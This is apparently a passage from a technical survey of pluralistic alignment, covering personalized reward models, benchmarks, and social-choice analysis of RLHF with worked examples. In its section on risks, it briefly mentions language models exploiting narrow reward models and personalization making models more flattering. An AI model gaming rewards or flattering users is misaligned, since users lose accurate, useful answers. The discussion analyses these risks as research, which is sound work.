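Users with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) cover both detail and caution. If every user had weights (1, 1), their choices would depend only on the sum of the two features, so the system could not learn to tell detail from caution, however many users it asked. This would not matter for those users, because the sum alone determines which answer they like best. It would matter for a new user with different weights, whom the theorems do not cover because they apply only to a fixed, finite set of users.

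Kang also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of shared features, that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that rewards vary continuously. The most demanding assumption is that every user has a single best answer to each prompt, with a reward higher than any other answer's by at least some fixed margin. This is hard to satisfy for text, where changing one word often makes no difference to anyone. Kang defends the assumption as a way of ignoring differences too small for people to notice.

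These assumptions may already account for most of the result. If two candidate models give all existing users nearly the same scores, the margin ensures that they also pick the same best answers, so confusing them does no harm. There may therefore be no population that meets the assumptions but not the diversity condition. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset also gets its fast rate from the same assumptions, without requiring diversity. The paper describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but the claim that it is sufficient seems better supported. The supporting experiments are simulations, and the main one has ten users who meet the diversity condition.

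### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular person wants. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with the user's past questions and a list of criteria for a good answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The reward model has to score the first answer higher.

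The best accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The models saw neither the user's history nor the criteria in this test, so the score mostly measures general judgment, though Ma and colleagues conclude from it that reward models struggle with personalization. When Gemini-3-Flash received the criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the hard part is working out what someone wants.

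Even the 75.94% may partly reflect things other than personal preference. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, though the difference on the personal criteria was much larger, about 3.4 points. A simple classifier using only the frequency of function words such as "the" and "of" could identify the preferred answer up to 65% of the time.

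Reward models designed for personalization did no better. VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL about 50%, though Ma and colleagues had to adapt both because the benchmark has only one question per user.

They also checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and separately to train that model further. Another language model then judged the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlation with benchmark scores was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, compared with at most 0.14 for two older personalized benchmarks. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with only six models that requires about 0.89. The reward model with the highest benchmark score performed best in both uses, but the one with the lowest score came second in both.

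### Several reward models that split as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a weighted set of reward models to split between any two answers in the same proportions as the raters, without trying to model individuals. If $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that score the first answer higher and $p^*$ is the share of raters who prefer it, the calibration error is the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over prompts and pairs of answers.

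If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, five equally weighted reward models have zero error on that pair when three of them favor A. A single reward model has to favor one answer, so its error is at least $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however large the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. In practice, they add one reward model at a time, training each on the remaining error. The resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single reward model.

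This method needs only the percentages, not who chose what. But many different populations produce the same percentages, so it can't show which views go together in the same person. A developer can still use the set for any of the Roadmap's three kinds of pluralism, by presenting all the resulting models' answers, letting the user choose a model, or drawing one at random.

Some reward models in the set might represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with raters unusually often while keeping the set approximately calibrated. This guarantee is weak on divisive questions, because the cutoff is a multiple of the lowest disagreement rate any reward model could achieve. If the best model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater 35% of the time, a cutoff of three times that rate would be 105% and would remove nothing.

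### Setting the weights by hand

Developers can also let people choose the weights directly. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) studied a version of direct preference optimization with a weight that balances helpfulness against a second objective. Each setting of the weight normally requires its own training run.

Adjusting the weight between two objectives is useful only if they conflict. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favored different answers in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight tested. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and changing the weight traded one off against the other.

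The conflict rate predicted the results poorly on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4. The rates were only 16% to 19%, but every trained model got worse on the second objective. Much of this apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, and scores on both objectives rose when Tsoi and Dönmez discouraged repetition.

To cover more settings without more training, they merged the two models trained at the nearest weights. On average, the merged model came closer to a directly trained model than the single nearest model did, but neither matched direct training reliably. All results come from single training runs of models with 7 billion parameters.

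Steering can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani propose a fidelity test that gives a positive score only if steering brings the model closer to the human target. Suppose 70% of a group say yes to a question and the model says yes 50% of the time before steering. If steering raises this to 95%, the error grows from 20 to 25 percentage points and the model fails. If steering raises it to 65%, the error falls to 5 points and the model passes. Developers could test personalized reward models in the same way, using each person's later choices as the target.

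### Risks and possible limits

One objection is that individual users provide too little data. PRISM averages only 5.7 conversations per user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, argue that reward models fitted to such narrow feedback are easier to exploit, so a language model may learn to get high scores without giving the user what they want. Sharing information between users helps. On new PRISM users, VRF's lead over PAL was largest when each user had made just one comparison. But this sharing relies on common patterns, so it may serve people with unusual tastes less well.

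Stereotyping is a greater risk when a system works from a profile. Learning weights from a person's choices avoids demographic labels, but a new user has no choices to learn from. Ma and colleagues found that adding raw user histories to ordinary reward models made them less accurate. Using a separate model to first turn the history into likely criteria for the current question restored the lost accuracy, and often gave better results than using no history. The study did not test for stereotyping.

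Personalization could also make models more flattering and narrow what users see. Cai and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on someone's past feedback may amplify their more extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly to avoid echo chambers. None of these experiments measured either harm. The closest evidence comes from Mundada and colleagues, who did not study personalized reward models but found that responses cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. The usual accuracy tests would not detect the problem, because if people prefer answers that agree with them, favoring agreement makes a reward model more accurate.

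Privacy is another concern, because a person's weights are a profile of them. Cai and colleagues suggest anonymizing the data, storing less of it and keeping it for a shorter time. Halpern and colleagues train on anonymous comparisons, as do Kalra and colleagues. This protects the original raters, but a system that adapts to a new user still has to learn about that user. These precautions are reasonable, though the experiments did not measure how much private information they protect.

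Tsoi and Dönmez provide direct evidence that limits users can't remove are needed. When they increased the weight on helpfulness, average harmlessness got worse, and they warn that someone could adjust the weights to get less safe answers. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personalized rewards with a shared safety model that filters out unsafe answers. In the earlier example, a developer could require a caution score of at least 0.3 before applying anyone's weights. Answer A, which scores 0.2, would then be unavailable even to the user who cares only about detail. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a question for governance.

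## Proofs and worked examples: where Pareto reasoning applies

Sorensen and colleagues apply Pareto comparison only to objectives. Economists usually define a Pareto improvement over people, so it is natural to extend the comparison to jurors' utilities and to the three kinds of pluralism. Social choice theorists have already proved many results about the aggregated reward. For the other designs, most results follow from the definitions, and two-person examples are enough to show them.

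### One reward for everyone

*Unanimity* is a very modest requirement for an aggregated reward. If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, A should get the higher reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this Pareto optimality in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* and note that every standard voting method satisfies it.

Whether RLHF satisfies it depends on the reward model. If the reward model can give each answer any score at all, and there are plenty of comparisons, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, named after an 18th-century voting rule. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in any one reward leaves the loss unchanged, which implies

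$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

where $z$ is the randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$ and is the same function for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

Unanimity follows if each rater's preferences are consistent. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third answer also prefers A to that answer. So A does at least as well as B against every other answer, and it also beats B.

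Pareto efficiency still doesn't settle how to rank answers that raters disagree about. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B. If these are the only two answers, A gets the higher reward. Now add C, a slightly worse copy of B, so that 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 0.7. B now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Pareto efficiency allows either result, because it only requires C to rank below B.

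The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes near-copies as a particular problem for language models, which often word the same answer in many ways. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others.

### How training can overrule everyone

Real reward models can't score every answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Ge and colleagues studied linear rewards, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Many personalized reward models do the same, but the rewards in this study use one set of weights for everybody. They proved that Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can rank answer B above answer A even though everyone prefers A.

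A linear reward that respects unanimity exists in this setting. Each rater's preferences are linear, so a developer could copy any one rater's weights and rank every unanimous pair correctly. But weights that misrank such a pair can have a lower training loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain this with an example that has only one rater, whose every preference is therefore unanimous. With numbers filled in, the rater has weights (0.5, 1), and the three answers have these features:

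| Answer | Features | Rater's score | Reward with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.1 |

The rater prefers C to B. Suppose the developer requires the reward's weight vector to have length 1. Each comparison adds $\ln(1+e^{-g})$ to the loss, where $g$ is the preferred answer's lead, so a larger lead lowers the loss even when the ranking is already correct. The rater's own weights, scaled to length 1, get all three comparisons right with a total loss of 1.68. The weights (1, 0) put C below B, but their total loss is 1.35 because they more than double A's lead over both other answers. The weights that minimize the total loss are very close to (1, 0).

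The limit on length is essential because without it, training could keep scaling up the rater's own weights until every lead was large. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget that training allocates to the comparisons that reduce the loss most. When several raters disagree, a similar limit can arise by itself. A disputed pair adds a loss in both directions, so a large lead for either answer results in a high loss.

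More flexible reward models do not solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable bounds on the parameters. Their polynomial counterexample uses $d(d+1)+2$ answers for degree $d$, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers. The theorems don't show how common these failures are.

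Changing which answers are compared can make a linear reward respect unanimous preferences again. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, as long as at least two raters have different weights. Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary with direction. Developers can equalize lengths by rescaling, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover all directions evenly. Ge and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top and never contradicts a unanimous preference.

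Hundreds of raters rarely all agree, so unanimity may matter little in their case. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation then means that the reward model scores an answer higher even though it is worse on every principle. The Roadmap uses Pareto comparison in a very similar way.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured violations on real preferences from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Their method first lets each statement's reward deviate from the linear formula, so that the rewards can satisfy unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. It penalizes linear weights that order pairs correctly only with the help of these deviations,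 then discards the deviations and keeps the weights.

The share of unanimous and majority preferences that the reward reversed fell from 17.51% with ordinary Bradley-Terry training to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues report this as a 16.12% reduction, meaning percentage points. Most of the reduction came from majority preferences. Violations of unanimity were already uncommon and fell from 2.24% to 0.44%. These percentages describe the comparisons used for fitting, so they do not show how well either reward would do on new answers.

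Training on a reward that respects unanimity doesn't guarantee that the language model will respect it too. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and A's reward is higher by 0.5, but the starting model writes B ten times as often. With a penalty strength of 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by $e$, or about 2.7, so the finished model still writes B almost four times as often as A.

### Choosing for a jury

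The Roadmap gives a family of welfare functions for jury-pluralistic benchmarks. For jurors with utilities $j_1,\dots,j_n$,

$$w_\alpha(j_1,\dots,j_n)=\begin{cases}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1\\[4pt] \left(\prod_{i=1}^n j_i\right)^{1/n} & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how strongly the function penalizes inequality. The function is the ordinary mean at $\alpha=0$ and the geometric mean at $\alpha=1$, and it approaches the worst-off juror's utility as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The following example applies the function to two jurors and three new answers.

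| Answer | Juror one | Juror two | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

A has the highest mean, while B has the highest geometric mean and minimum. The preferred answer changes from A to B at an $\alpha$ of about 0.4. Pareto comparison only rules out C, which is worse than B for both jurors. It doesn't rank A against B, so an answer that serves juror two very badly still counts as efficient. The choice between A and B depends on how much inequality to accept, which someone has to decide by choosing $\alpha$.

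If all utilities are positive, every finite $\alpha$ leads to a Pareto-efficient choice, because $w_\alpha$ rises whenever one juror gains and nobody loses. Maximizing the minimum doesn't guarantee this, because it ties (0.5, 0.5) with (0.5, 0.9), even though the second answer is a Pareto improvement. To fix this, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose breaking ties for the highest minimum by choosing the option with the highest weighted average, where everyone has a positive weight.

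*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum to train a single shared language model. The method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and then repeatedly updates the language model in favor of whichever group currently has the lowest reward. In a test with simulated raters, one group was ten times as large as the other. A single reward model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

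The language model trained on that single reward beat the starting model 55% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5% and 60%, so both groups did better. Compared with a single reward trained on a 2-to-1 mix, the larger group did slightly worse (57.5% against 57.8%) and the smaller group much better (60% against 44%). The test had only 50 prompts, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The scores are averages for each group, so some members may have done worse even if their group did better.

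A clear advantage of Pareto comparison over welfare functions is that it needs no common scale between people, because it uses only each juror's own ranking. Suppose juror two doubles every utility they report, so that A becomes (0.9, 0.4) and B becomes (0.5, 1.0). Nobody's preferences have changed, but B now wins on the mean. Doubling doesn't change which option wins on the geometric mean, but moving the zero point can. If juror two adds 1 to every original score, A wins on the geometric mean instead of B.

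Ordinary comparison data may lack the information a welfare function needs. As in the earlier 60-to-40 example, pooled choices can look the same whether preferences are weak or strongly opposed, and an egalitarian welfare function should treat these cases very differently. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that two comparisons per rater are enough under mild conditions, provided the developer records who made them.

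Developers can also maximize average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the preferences of 2,387 people over language model answers, assuming that utilities are linear in a set of features. When they maximized only the average, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented this but lowered the average, mainly because a few people's minimums were hard to meet. Pareto efficiency can't determine whether that protection justifies the lower average.

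### Giving each person their own answer

Personalization avoids the choice between A and B. If juror one gets A and juror two gets B, their utilities are (0.9, 0.5), a Pareto improvement on all three shared answers. More generally, if each person gets their favorite from a set of answers, no shared answer from that set can be better for anyone. The same reasoning applies to a steerable model when every user chooses the setting that suits them best. This is the strongest Pareto argument for any of the designs, and it doesn't require a welfare function or a common utility scale.

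Personalization does need accurate estimates. Suppose the system gives each juror the right answer with probability $q$ and the other juror's answer otherwise. Juror two's expected utility is then $0.5q+0.2(1-q)$, which is below the 0.5 from a shared B unless $q=1$. So with any error, personalization is no longer a Pareto improvement on B. It can still be worthwhile, since average utility exceeds that of the best shared answer when $q$ is above about 57%, but that justification requires comparing one juror's gain with the other's loss.

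The argument also assumes that an answer affects only the person who receives it. Suppose A helps juror one write a harsh complaint about a neighbor. The neighbor's utility is 0.3 if juror one sends A and 0.6 if juror one sends B. Moving juror one from B to A is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves the neighbor worse off. A personalized reward model trained only on its user's choices has no term for this loss.

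An assistant can give each resident different advice about car-free streets, but the city has to adopt one plan. Wojtowicz and colleagues study other cases that require a single decision, such as allocating kidneys and distributing donated food. Personalized reward models can still help by estimating what each person wants, but a welfare function or voting rule then has to combine the estimates.

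### Answering by lottery

A lottery over Pareto-efficient answers can itself be inefficient. Suppose half of a population wants an answer with utilities (1, 0) and the other half wants one with utilities (0, 1). A distributionally pluralistic model would run an even lottery between them, which gives each side 0.5 on average. If a compromise with utilities (0.6, 0.6) is available, both sides would do better on average with that. Each answer in the lottery is still Pareto-efficient by itself, because the side that prefers it gets 1 and would drop to 0.6 under the compromise.

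This comparison requires more than rankings. Both sides rank the compromise below their own favorite answer and above the other side's, but that doesn't show whether they prefer it to a coin flip between the two. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 to each side, the coin flip would be better for both. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) notes that such numerical utilities are often seen as arbitrary or unrealistic in social choice. Even so, the comparison doesn't require measuring one side's utility against the other's.

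Social choice theorists call this kind of lottery *random dictatorship*. It draws one person at random and chooses that person's favorite option, so each option's chance of winning equals the share of people who like it best. A distributional model gives the options the same probabilities if people's answers are their favorites. Random dictatorship respects unanimity, and nobody gains by lying about their favorite, since their report only matters if they are drawn.

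Random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone likes. Suppose nine equal groups each have a favorite option worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a tenth option is worth 0.95 to everyone. Random dictatorship never chooses the tenth option, so each person's expected utility is only about 0.11. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the best option's average utility can be higher than random dictatorship's by a factor close to the number of options.

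Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss has no upper limit in their model, where they measure welfare relative to choosing at random. The loss can be large when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. The researchers did not find this pattern in their four datasets, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible welfare.

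They also find a link to ordinary RLHF. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, a model that follows the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities has the same average effect on each person as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. This result again assumes linear utilities, and it doesn't cover the stronger optimization developers commonly apply to push the model toward the answer with the highest reward.

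The Pareto objection applies to a distributional model only when people bear the consequences of the answer it samples. It doesn't apply when the model is used to simulate a survey, because a simulator should be judged by how closely its answers match the population's. If half the population would answer yes and half no, an accurate simulator should give each answer half the time, even if everyone would be happier with a compromise.

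### Adding one more view

Adding another reasonable view to an Overton-pluralistic answer can make it worse for some readers, because they also care about length and clarity. It can only help on a benchmark that measures coverage alone. Suppose an answer about car-free streets omits the view of the 20% of readers who want no change. Those readers rate it 0.2, and the other 80% rate it 0.8. Adding the missing view raises the 20% group's rating to 0.7 but makes the answer longer, which lowers everyone else's rating to 0.75. The mean rises from 0.68 to 0.74 and the minimum from 0.2 to 0.7, but this isn't a Pareto improvement, because most readers are slightly worse off. Most people would probably still call the longer answer better, so the Pareto test seems too strict to be a useful guide here.

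The result also depends on which views the developer admits. With the 25% minimum from the earlier example, adding the view held by the 20% would not raise the score on a coverage benchmark, although those people would benefit. Adding a popular but poorly supported claim that the window admits would raise the score, even if readers ended up worse informed.
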